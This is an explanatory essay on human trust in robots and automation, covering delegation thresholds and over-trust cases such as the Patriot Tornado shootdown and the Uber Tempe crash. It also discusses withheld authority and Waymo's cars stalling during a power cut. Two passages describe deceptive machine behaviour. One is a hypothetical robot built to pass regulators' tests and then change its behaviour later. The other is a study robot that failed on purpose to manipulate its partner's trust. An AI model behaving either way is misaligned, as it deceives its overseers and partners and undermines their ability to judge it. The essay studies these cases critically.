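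Participants' ratings of a drone's capability and risk-taking both contributed to their trust in it. With the other rating held constant, a drone rated 10 points higher for capability got about 4 points more trust, and one rated 10 points higher for risk-taking got about 2 points more. But whether participants let the drone choose depended on what they wanted. The paper's coefficients imply that a 10-point rise in perceived risk-taking reduced the odds of delegating by about 16 per cent among people who preferred the cautious option, and increased the odds by about 24 per cent among people with the opposite preference. These figures are averages over three tasks, and in one of them the researchers recorded a preference for accuracy instead of risk.

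A statistical model that predicted delegation from the overall trust rating alone fitted the decisions much worse than one that also included perceived capability, perceived intention and the participant's own preference. Participants also reported more trust when they thought a person was in control, but they did not delegate significantly more often. Reported trust therefore did not fully predict reliance, just as an operator may trust a controller but be too busy to switch it on.

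The study's stakes were low, since participants earned three dollars with a chance of another ten, and no one could get hurt. Anyone could also see from a few choices whether the drone was bold or cautious. A robot with a hidden objective would be harder to judge. Devitt imagines one that passes every test regulators can devise because its makers have programmed it to change its behaviour at a later date. People would trust it more after more successful trials, but they would learn nothing from those trials about when its behaviour would change.

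### How closely trust follows capability

Resolution and specificity, the two measures that Lee and See add to calibration, describe how closely trust follows differences in competence. If engineers raise a robot's success rate from 60 to 95 per cent, one operator's trust might rise from 60 to 90 on a 100-point scale, and another's from 75 to 80. The second operator's trust has poor resolution, but a researcher who looked only at averages could miss this, because her average trust is close to the robot's average success rate.

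Trust can be functionally specific, temporally specific, or both. An operator whose trust is functionally specific might rely on a robot to find a shelf but check its work when it reads a label. If her trust is also temporally specific, it falls when dust covers the camera and recovers when someone cleans the lens.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues found that a robot's own characteristics, especially its performance, influenced trust more than the environment did. It found only weak evidence that the person's characteristics mattered. This gives engineers a reason to expect that a better robot will earn more trust. But an average effect across studies does not show that an individual's trust has good resolution, because trust can rise with performance but by far too little.

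Devitt even proposes that trust rises with a machine's competence only until the machine is about as good as a person, then falls as people lose the ability to follow what it is doing. Devitt's example is a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move was strong, but Lee found it so strange that he left the table. Devitt says the proposal still needs empirical testing.

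People find it hard to notice when a robot's capability changes. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports an experiment in which 20 people worked with a robot on a series of tasks with two possible outcomes and were poor at detecting changes in its reliability. Part of the difficulty is statistical. If a robot's failure rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, an observer should expect two failures in 20 attempts instead of one, but she could easily have seen two by chance before the change.

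People also differ in how much they adjust their trust. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that compared people who scored high and low on complacency, a general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, the high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and the low scorers 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine. A manager who chose the most suspicious applicants to supervise robots might therefore get worse supervision.

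In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants drive a robot through a difficult task, switching as they chose between control modes with different amounts of autonomy. In some runs the robot's autonomy became unreliable for a while, and the researchers varied when this happened. These drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed.

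Early drops in a robot's reliability also affected trust differently from drops in the middle or at the end of a run. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured trust during the run, since people remember the beginning and end best and a questionnaire at the end can hide the effect of timing. According to Yanco's *Designing Robots for Humans*, 12 people in these experiments drove with changing reliability alone, and 16 also received feedback about the robot's confidence. Their pay depended on speed, collisions, wrong turns and a second task. With feedback, operators chose between control modes better but switched more often and had more work to do. Their trust did not differ, so a designer who looked only at trust would have missed these effects.

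An analysis of what predicted trust in the 2012 experiment found that participants tied it more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This is a problem for anyone who uses trust to gauge capability, because an operator who crashes while driving manually may think better or worse of the robot although its competence has not changed. According to the project report published by Grantome, operators also trusted the robot more when they were less aware of its situation. Having less information about the robot should make a person less certain of its ability, so this increase in trust does not look well calibrated.

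Trust also responds to the harm an error causes. In *A matter of consequences*, 154 people followed an interactive storyboard about a robot, and its errors reduced trust more when they came early and had severe consequences. But a more harmful error is not necessarily better evidence of incompetence, since a robot that drops a vase may have made the same mistake as one that drops a cushion. People who lower their trust more for the vase are mixing how likely the robot is to fail with how much harm a failure would do. They need to judge the two separately to decide how much freedom to give the robot.

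### When freedom is worth granting

Devitt argues that the more impact a decision has, the more trust it requires. On a scale from 0 to 1, a patient might need to trust a brain surgeon at 0.99, while a shopper might need to trust a checkout clerk at only 0.65. These numbers are illustrative, but a short calculation shows where such thresholds come from.

Let p be the robot's chance of success when it works alone, G the gain from a success, L the loss from a failure and c the cost of supervision. A robot working alone earns pG − (1 − p)L on average. If a supervisor prevents every failure, so that the job always succeeds, the supervised robot earns G − c. Freedom pays when the first amount is larger:

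pG − (1 − p)L > G − c

Rearranging the terms gives:

(1 − p)(G + L) < c

The left side is the average cost of doing without the supervisor, because each failure forfeits the gain and incurs the loss. Freedom pays when this is less than her cost. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > 1 − c/(G + L)

Suppose the inspection robot at the pumping station has G = 1 and c = 0.5. If a bad photograph of a gauge means a loss of 9, the robot should work alone once its chance of success exceeds 0.95. If closing the wrong valve means a loss of 999, the threshold is 0.9995. A robot that succeeds at either job 98 per cent of the time gains an average of 0.8 when it photographs gauges alone, compared with 0.5 under supervision, but loses an average of 19 when it closes valves alone.

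A manager can therefore hold the same correct belief about the robot's reliability in both cases, yet grant one permission and refuse the other. Better engineering raises p, while a wider permission usually raises L because the robot can do more damage when it fails. If she asks only whether she trusts the robot, she will overlook L.

The higher threshold is also much harder to verify. If every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, a robot with a success rate of 0.95 has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of completing 59 attempts without a failure. A run that long is therefore reasonable evidence that the robot does better than 0.95. Equally strong evidence that it does better than 0.9995 would take a run of about 6,000. An operator could see 59 inspections in a few weeks, but she will hardly ever see enough attempts to judge whether a robot meets the threshold for the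 valves.

Real supervisors miss things. If the supervisor prevents only a share s of the failures and turns those into successes, her work saves s(1 − p)(G + L) on average, and the threshold becomes:

p > 1 − c/(s(G + L))

| Share of failures the supervisor prevents | Threshold if a failure costs 9 | Threshold if a failure costs 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 80% | 0.9375 | 0.999375 |
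| 50% | 0.90 | 0.999 |

The thresholds fall because a worse supervisor is worth less, even though the robot working alone is no safer than before. The managers' third option is to leave the robot switched off. With a supervisor who prevents half of the failures and a loss of 9, the free robot and the supervised one both break even at p = 0.90. Above that the free robot earns more, and below it both lose money, so this supervisor is never the best choice. Supervision can be the best of the three options only if s is greater than c/G. For example, a supervisor who costs half of what a success is worth has to prevent more than half of the failures.

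Supervisors can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. Losses from those runs add to the cost of the supervisors' wages, so the threshold falls further. And s may depend on p, since a person who almost never sees a failure may stop looking for one. A supervisor's detection rate measured with an unreliable prototype may therefore not hold for the finished robot.

People do not necessarily decide this way. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2019) presents a risk-based framework for trust that borrows from game theory. The researchers' own experiments supported some of its predictions and conflicted with others. The calculation shows what a person should do if she knows the four quantities, so researchers can compare it with what she does.

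The order of a robot's jobs can help her learn p before L becomes large. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot cleared a table with a human partner while estimating the partner's trust. The study tested 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first, which gave people evidence of its skill while its mistakes would do little harm. It also sometimes failed on purpose to adjust their trust and improve the team's results. A partner who mistook these failures for real ones would underestimate p, and would have a new reason to doubt the robot's honesty if they discovered the trick.

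### Varying the freedom itself

None of these experiments shows how trust responds to freedom alone, because the researchers measured the robot's freedom but did not set it. Xie and colleagues varied the drone's capability and intention, but the participants decided how much freedom it had. Desai and colleagues varied reliability and let the operators choose the control mode.

*Can We Control It?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) compared people's reactions to robots that could disregard human commands with their reactions to robots that could not. People found the robots that could disregard commands more threatening to their safety, their resources and their sense of what is distinctive about being human. But people can feel threatened by a robot and still trust its competence. The description may also have changed what people thought the robots could do, because a machine that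 can refuse an order sounds cleverer than one that only obeys.

In a survey that Yanco describes, 176 people answered questions about several ways of parking a car, including a car that parks itself but lets the driver override it and one that parks itself with no override. This contrast is cleaner because both cars can park equally well and differ only in the control the driver has. However, the respondents only imagined the cars, so they could not learn how well each one parked.

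A full test would combine the two approaches. Some participants would work with a robot that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and others with one that succeeds 95 per cent. In each group, only half of the robots would need approval before acting. All participants would see the same number of attempts, and the researchers would measure trust in the robot's competence separately from trust in its intentions. The results would show whether people infer that a robot allowed to work alone must be good at the job. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used this design.

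## Why do people give robots more freedom than they can handle?

People can over-trust even a very capable robot, because over-trust depends on what the robot can do in its current situation. Suppose a robot has carried linen along a hospital's corridors for a year without an accident. Its managers have good evidence that it can cope with corridors, but little evidence that it can cross the car park to another building, because nobody has seen whether it stops for a reversing van. If they send it across, it may have more freedom than it can handle, even though it is as capable as before. Bradshaw and colleagues worry that people in authority will overlook this dependence on the situation and concentrate on adding autonomy.

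### How over-trust develops

Nobody can try a robot everywhere, so people have to generalize from the successes they have seen. Sanneman and Shah therefore suggest that a robot's explanations should include both its overall record, such as the average distance a car drives between failures, and its record in particular settings. The overall figure gives users a starting estimate for places where they have not tried the robot.

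An average failure rate can also mislead people. Suppose a car fails once in 10,000 miles on motorways and once in 200 miles in cities, and its owner does 98 per cent of her driving on motorways. She will see about two failures in 10,000 miles, or roughly one every 5,000 miles. If she applies that rate to city driving, she will get about 25 times as many failures as she expects.

People also become less watchful when a machine works well. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reviews research on "automation complacency", a drop in performance when people monitor a machine inadequately. Researchers have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial work. People detect failures less well when failures are rare,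 so they tend to supervise a machine less well as it becomes more reliable. A trusting temperament does not fully explain this, since people who scored high on complacency in Singh and colleagues' experiment caught more failures than those who scored low.

A drop in vigilance can cancel out an engineering improvement. Suppose a robot fails once in 100 jobs and its supervisor catches nine failures in ten, so one job in 1,000 goes wrong. Engineers then reduce the failure rate to one in 500, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees a failure, catches only half of them. One job in 1,000 still goes wrong. If the managers notice only the lower failure rate and give the robot riskier work, the result will be worse than before.

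Monitoring a robot takes effort, and on most days that effort produces no visible result. Uber, whose test car was involved in the Tempe crash, required its operators to watch the road and the driving system while holding their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. An operator doing this has to stay almost as alert as a driver while having much less to do.

Neglect time helps explain why this is hard. If an operator has only a few seconds to prevent a crash, she can never safely look away for longer than that. But when the car drives for an hour without trouble, it seems to tolerate an hour of neglect, and she has plenty of opportunity to do something else. Her attention can lapse even if she isn't tired. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor in the Tempe crash, where the operator had been driving for about 45 minutes.

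A product's name can suggest that it is more competent than it is. The NTSB gave Nissan's ProPilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot as examples of names that can add to public confusion. All three systems only assisted drivers, who still had to watch the road and respond to hazards. Engineers and regulators put such systems at Level 2 or below on a 0-to-5 scale from the standards body SAE International, but the NTSB doubted that the public could easily relate to those levels. A machine's behaviour can also mislead people. A driver can't tell from how smoothly a car stays in its lane whether it would recognize a person pushing a bicycle.

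### Following a robot out of a fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people over-trust robots only because they have not seen one fail. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, each participant first followed a robot to a conference room, supposedly to read an article and answer questions about it. The robot guided half of the participants well and the other half badly. The researchers then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm, and each participant had to choose whether to follow the robot's directions.

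All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it perform poorly a few minutes earlier. With a group that small, about a fifth of the wider population could still refuse to follow a robot that had failed. The experiment also cannot show whether the failure reduced people's trust, because everyone in both groups followed the robot and some may have done so despite trusting it less.

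The researchers also tried other kinds of failure in small exploratory studies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* gives a total of 42 recruits, which leaves 16 for these extra studies. Across the whole project, the robot led some people in circles or into the wrong room. In other cases it stopped moving and a researcher announced that it had broken down. In one of the exploratory studies, the robot pointed participants towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most of them did not leave the way they had come in. Some may have stayed beside the robot waiting for better directions, so this result does not show that most of them entered the dark room.

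The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. According to CBS News, the researchers thought participants saw it as an authority figure and were more inclined to trust it under the stress of a fire. If so, a label or a role can outweigh evidence that people have just seen for themselves. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, added that people seem to overestimate how much robots know about the world.

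One objection is that the participants trusted the people behind the robot. They had come to a university study, and the researchers had told them that it would test the robot's ability to guide people. A participant could reasonably assume that no researcher would let a robot lead her into danger. She might also have thought that the building's managers had programmed the emergency exits into the robot, so getting lost on the way to a conference room didn't mean it would get the exits wrong. Or she might not have believed the fire was real. In each case following the robot would be sensible, and we would learn little from the experiment about how people judge a robot's competence.

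CBS News reports that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency, which counts somewhat against the objection. Experimenters were also responsible for those robots, so confidence in experimenters cannot be the whole explanation. But a simulation may differ from a smoky corridor in many ways besides the lack of an emergency, so the comparison does not show that stress made the difference.

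A later exploratory study, *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), examined whether evacuees would follow a robot or a crowd, and how the robot's mistakes affected their choice. It also compared robots that stay with evacuees to "shepherd" them out with robots that "hand off" the people they are guiding. Setting the robot against a crowd is a better test of its authority than letting it give the only directions. However, a person who chooses the robot over the crowd may still be trusting whoever installed it. To find out, researchers would have to vary what people are told about where the robot came from while keeping its behaviour the same.

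### Patriot missile batteries in 2003

In the evacuation experiment, the person who judged the robot also decided whether to follow it. At work, an organization often decides what a machine may do, while an operator decides from moment to moment how closely to check it. An accident that seems to result from the operator's misplaced trust may therefore have begun with the organization's decision, in which the operator had no part.

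On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

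Patriot was very good at its main job of stopping ballistic missiles. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, eight of them successfully and the ninth probably so. The system was less reliable at recognizing friendly aircraft. It identified hostile missiles by features such as their flight profile and their failure to answer an electronic challenge known as "identification friend or foe". Its programmers had used very broad criteria to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent, and its transponder did not answer the challenge. The inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about.

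The Army gave Patriot no general air defence role in the war, but the rules let a battery fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. The software classified the target and the crew fired, but the Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their display showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them, and the target had not responded to their challenge. They had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery. They had also not loaded one of the sets of identification codes that all Coalition aircraft were using. According to the Ministry of Defence, knowing more about the surrounding airspace would probably have helped them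 recognize the Tornado as friendly. Waiting might also have prevented the mistake, since the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The inquiry listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors, where "autonomous" means that the crew were working without full links to their headquarters. Like a robot given more freedom than it can handle, the crew had a lot of freedom from their commanders but too little information to use it well.

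According to the Defense Science Board, a protocol suited to heavy missile attack was dangerous in Iraq. Automatic operation makes sense when most incoming objects are hostile and there are too many for people to check. In Iraq, there were nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 friendly flights. With about 60 Patriot units watching the sky, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

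At that scale, even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose the batteries observe friendly aircraft a million times and misclassify them once in every 500,000 observations. The software is right 99.9998 per cent of the time, but it still produces two false targets alongside the nine real ones. Crews who fire at every target will fire at friendly aircraft in two engagements out of 11. In reality, Patriot batteries fired on Coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three crew members. In the second, the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

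The Tornado's loss is hard to blame on the battery crew's individual over-trust. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports the American finding that the crew followed existing procedures and rules of engagement when they fired. The Army had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on identifying false alarms. Commanders also had reason to expect trouble with electronic identification. The Defense Science Board noted that it had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

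The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of Patriot's major actions. That alone would not have been enough, because a crew with the same display and the same minute to decide would have had little reason to overrule the software. The task force also called for repairs to the identification system and better information sharing between air defence units, which would give operators grounds for a veto.

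### The Tempe test car in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Unlike the Patriot crew, who were paying attention but lacked information, the car's operator had a clear view of the road but was not looking at it.

The car, a modified Volvo, could change lanes, turn and stop at traffic lights on an 11.2-mile loop that Uber had mapped in advance. It could detect pedestrians, but its software did not allow for the possibility that someone might intend to cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking a person consistently as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's previous positions and treated it as new. The NTSB reconstructed what happened:

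| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
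| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second delay before acting | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Steers left |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

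An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and react in time to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. During her last long glance, which took up about 5 of the final 6 seconds, the car travelled roughly 100 metres.

Her experience may have encouraged her to look away. She had completed the route 73 times with the system in control. Even if the car had no dangerous failures on those laps, they would be strong evidence only that it failed on fewer than about one lap in 25. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but some of those drives may have gone well only because an operator stepped in. A record of supervised driving overstates what a car can do alone unless the company also counts these interventions.

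Uber let operators switch the system on only on a mapped route. This restriction was not enough, because the car could still meet situations on that route that it could not handle. Operators had occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it, so the NTSB considered this a risk that the company should have anticipated.

The same car also showed under-reliance. Volvo had fitted it with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. The companies had technical reasons, including possible interference between the two sets of radar. In simulations by Volvo that assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. A single rating of the car's autonomy would hide both of Uber's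 mistakes, which were giving its system the freedom to drive through a city at night and withholding a braking ability the car already had.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency had contributed. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. A new tablet made it easier to record events, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use it. Cameras inside the cars could have revealed phone use, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. The company had never reprimanded the operator, and had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017.

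The operator and Uber made separate errors. The operator relied on the car to handle a road she should have been watching. Uber let the car use that road with one person as almost the only protection against its known limitations, although decades of research had shown that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Replacing the operator would have corrected only her error.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed both the cars and how they were supervised. The software now accounted for people crossing the road anywhere and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Each car again had two operators. One only had to watch the road and take over when necessary, and a camera system alerted that operator after several seconds of looking away. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

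Public authorities had also given self-driving cars freedom with little oversight. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving vehicles met only twice, and that officials had collected no safety information from the companies. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked developers for safety self-assessments but did not require them. By the time of the NTSB report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the regulator require the assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and explain how they would manage inattentive operators.

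### Drivers who supervise their own cars

A test operator has training, an employer and sometimes a camera watching her. The owner of a car with a supervised driving system may have none of these. Unlike a driverless taxi, this kind of car needs someone to watch the road all the time, even while it steers and controls its own speed.

By 2019 the NTSB had found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the probable causes of two crashes involving supervised systems, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and in Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect when drivers were not engaged and alert them. Most described their plans and current efforts to reduce misuse, including possible improvements to driver monitoring. At the time of the Tempe report, the NTSB still classed the recommendation as open but considered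 the response acceptable.

Better monitoring addresses the decline in vigilance more directly than it addresses mistaken generalization. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at her phone, but not that she is watching the road and wrongly expects the car to stop for a pedestrian. She may wait a second or two for the car to brake before braking herself, which would use up much of the time that an attentive operator had in Tempe. To avoid this delay, she needs to know which hazards the car cannot handle.

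A private driver chooses when to switch the system on, so she has more responsibility for granting it freedom than Uber's operator had. But the manufacturer has already chosen the system's name, how it checks her attention and how soon it warns her. She decides using the information those choices give her, and few owners could test the system well enough to correct a false impression before they need to brake.

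## Why do people withhold authority from capable robots?

Investigators tend to discover over-trust because they look into the accidents it causes. Withheld authority is easier to miss. If a pipe bursts because managers had forbidden a robot to close a valve that it could have closed in time, the incident report will probably describe the burst pipe without mentioning the restriction.

Suppose an inspection robot at a pumping station has learned to close valves, but its manager still forbids it to do so. She may have seen it make mistakes and now underestimate its reliability. She may judge its reliability correctly but fear the damage a rare failure could cause. The ban may date from an older, clumsier model, or she may expect to be blamed if something goes wrong. In every case the robot reports a leak and waits, so its behavior doesn't reveal the reason for the ban. Identifying the reason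 requires finding out what would change the manager's mind.

| Cause | How to test for it | When the caution is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust after seeing errors | Ask her how often the robot succeeds, and compare her answer with its record | The record is as poor as she thinks |
| High losses from rare failures | Ask whether she would allow the same action where a failure would be cheap | The alternative is safer, or the evidence for the robot is thin |
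| A rule that lags behind capability | Ask whether she would write the same rule today | The conditions behind the rule still hold |
| She answers for the outcome | Ask whether she would allow it if someone else accepted responsibility | She would take the blame for failures she could not prevent |

People can have several reasons for withholding authority from a robot at once. If a manager underestimates a robot and also fears being blamed for its mistakes, showing her its record will not persuade her to give it authority. A researcher who tried only that might wrongly conclude that her low trust had no effect.

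A large possible loss can favour using the robot, because people make mistakes too. Suppose closing the wrong valve causes a loss of 999 units, and the robot does it once in 5,000 jobs while the night technician does it once in 1,000. The average loss per job is then about 0.2 units with the robot and about 1 with the technician. But if the manager has seen the robot close only 200 valves, she has little evidence that its error rate is that low. Keeping the technician is then sensible caution, and it becomes under-reliance only if she ignores better evidence when it arrives.

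### Losing confidence after an error

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people abandon a good statistical model after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used information such as test scores and essay quality to predict how well real students had done, as a percentile of their class. Some participants made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. Others saw the model's predictions, a third group did both, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

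The model predicted better than the participants, but neither did well. Its predictions would have earned them an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for their own. People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. They also rated their confidence in it lower, at about 2.6 on a five-point scale compared with 3.1. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

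The same thing happened in all four studies that varied what people saw. In two of these, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their average error was about twice the model's. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons (p = 0.11).

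Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because in practice the model missed by 23 percentiles on average, and people who had not seen this may well have expected better. But the participants were wrong to turn to a human forecaster who did worse. Most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A manager makes the same mistake if she remembers everything a robot has dropped but doesn't count what her staff drop.

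People do not always abandon a machine that errs. Everyone in the Georgia Tech evacuation experiment followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. The forecasters may have reacted differently because they had an alternative they believed in, their own predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model when it competed against a stranger's predictions than against their own, though this compares two separate experiments. If the same holds for robots, the staff whose work a robot would take over may be the hardest to persuade.

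*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports that people's aversion to algorithms disappears as the error they are told about becomes smaller. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This is encouraging for designers, but a bad adjustment to a forecast in an experiment costs a few dollars at most, while overriding a robot's braking may do more harm than leaving it alone.

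### Who answers for the outcome

A manager whose trust in a robot exactly matches its ability may still refuse it permission because she will have to answer for what it does. In 2012, Flemisch and colleagues, who were developing highly automated cars in a European research project, set out how responsibility should relate to ability, authority and control.

In their account, ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, tools and staff, so it is broader than competence. Authority is what an actor, human or machine, is allowed to do. Control is actually influencing the situation so that it develops as the actor prefers. People assign responsibility beforehand to motivate an actor, and use it afterwards to decide who should be blamed.

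Flemisch and colleagues want these properties to be consistent, which means that for every actor:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

An actor should not have authority over a task it cannot perform, or responsibility for a task it has no authority to influence. The actor with more control should also have more responsibility. A machine's share of responsibility falls on the people behind it, such as its developers.

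Suppose the robot has 90 per cent of the control over the valves and the manager has 10 per cent, but company policy holds her responsible for everything. Her responsibility greatly exceeds her control. The company could correct this by moving responsibility to the robot's makers or to the department that bought it. The manager probably cannot do that, but she can take back control by banning the robot from touching the valves. The ban protects her even if she closes valves less reliably than the robot.

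An employee who withholds authority from a capable robot may be acting sensibly for herself, even if her decision is bad for the company. If the robot would prevent ten floods a year and cause one needless shutdown, she may take the blame for the shutdown and get no credit for the floods that never happened. Better evidence about the robot will not change her mind, because she already knows it is good. To change her mind, the company would have to change what it holds her responsible for.

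The consistency rule is better at ruling out over-trust than under-reliance. A robot that could handle 90 per cent of a task but has authority over only 10 per cent satisfies the rule. Flemisch and colleagues mention a tendency for authority to rise to match ability, but do not strictly require it. Their rule is also a proposal for designers, and they use the percentages to draw diagrams. It does not measure how often fear of blame leads people to withhold authority.

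The project shows how a legal rule can leave authority with someone who lacks the ability to handle the situation. In one emergency, the car must act faster than a driver can react, so the automation takes control, but the driver can still override it. Flemisch and colleagues knowingly accepted this inconsistency to comply with the liability law and regulations of the time. The Convention on Road Traffic, for example, required drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

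Engineers often treat final human authority as a principle of good design as well as a legal requirement. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether humans should have final authority depends on the context, and use probability theory to support letting a machine take over in some cases. Giving the driver final authority is sensible when she has time to use it, but in the last half-second before a crash, it can help only if the machine is wrong and she happens to be right.

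### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights at major junctions, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and described videos of several cars standing in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing.

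According to a photo caption on that report, one of the cars could not detect the traffic lights, which would make the stoppage a failure of capability. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days after the power cut began, gives a different explanation. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and take turns, and may occasionally request a "confirmation check" before the car proceeds. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for a response and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

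Waymo did not state how many requests it received or how many people were answering them, but a simple example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 8. If a power cut raises the number to 15, the queue grows by 5 a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting. The last of them will wait another half an hour. Cutting the requests by a little over a third would prevent the queue from growing.

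The staff had the authority to confirm a car's decision but not enough time to do it for every car. In Flemisch and colleagues' terms, the staff's authority exceeded their ability, which includes time and personnel. A confirmation rule can work well when one junction loses power and fail when hundreds do, even though the cars and staff are just as competent. Waymo says the procedure had been effective in smaller outages.

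The order in which staff answer requests matters too. Some robotaxis were blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Confirming that the third car in a queue may cross doesn't help if the first is still waiting. Staff may therefore have to free particular cars before the others or together with them, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

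Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and said it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. This suggests that the rule had lagged behind the cars' capability. The rule also had a clear reason, because a car that misjudges a dark junction could kill someone, and checks caused little disruption while the fleet was small. Once the fleet had grown, a large outage made the checks much more disruptive, because the waiting cars blocked traffic. Under the delegation threshold, more disruptive supervision lowers the success rate at which a car should proceed alone.

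However, this explanation comes from Waymo, whose cars were blocking the streets, and excessive caution reflects better on the company than cars that could not cope. The 7,000 successful crossings do not establish that the cars could cope, because Waymo did not report how many attempts failed or how many of the crossings came after a person had confirmed them. Junctions in a city-wide power cut may also be harder than a single broken light, with more traffic, confused drivers and police directing cars by hand, so some of the requests for confirmation may have been justified.

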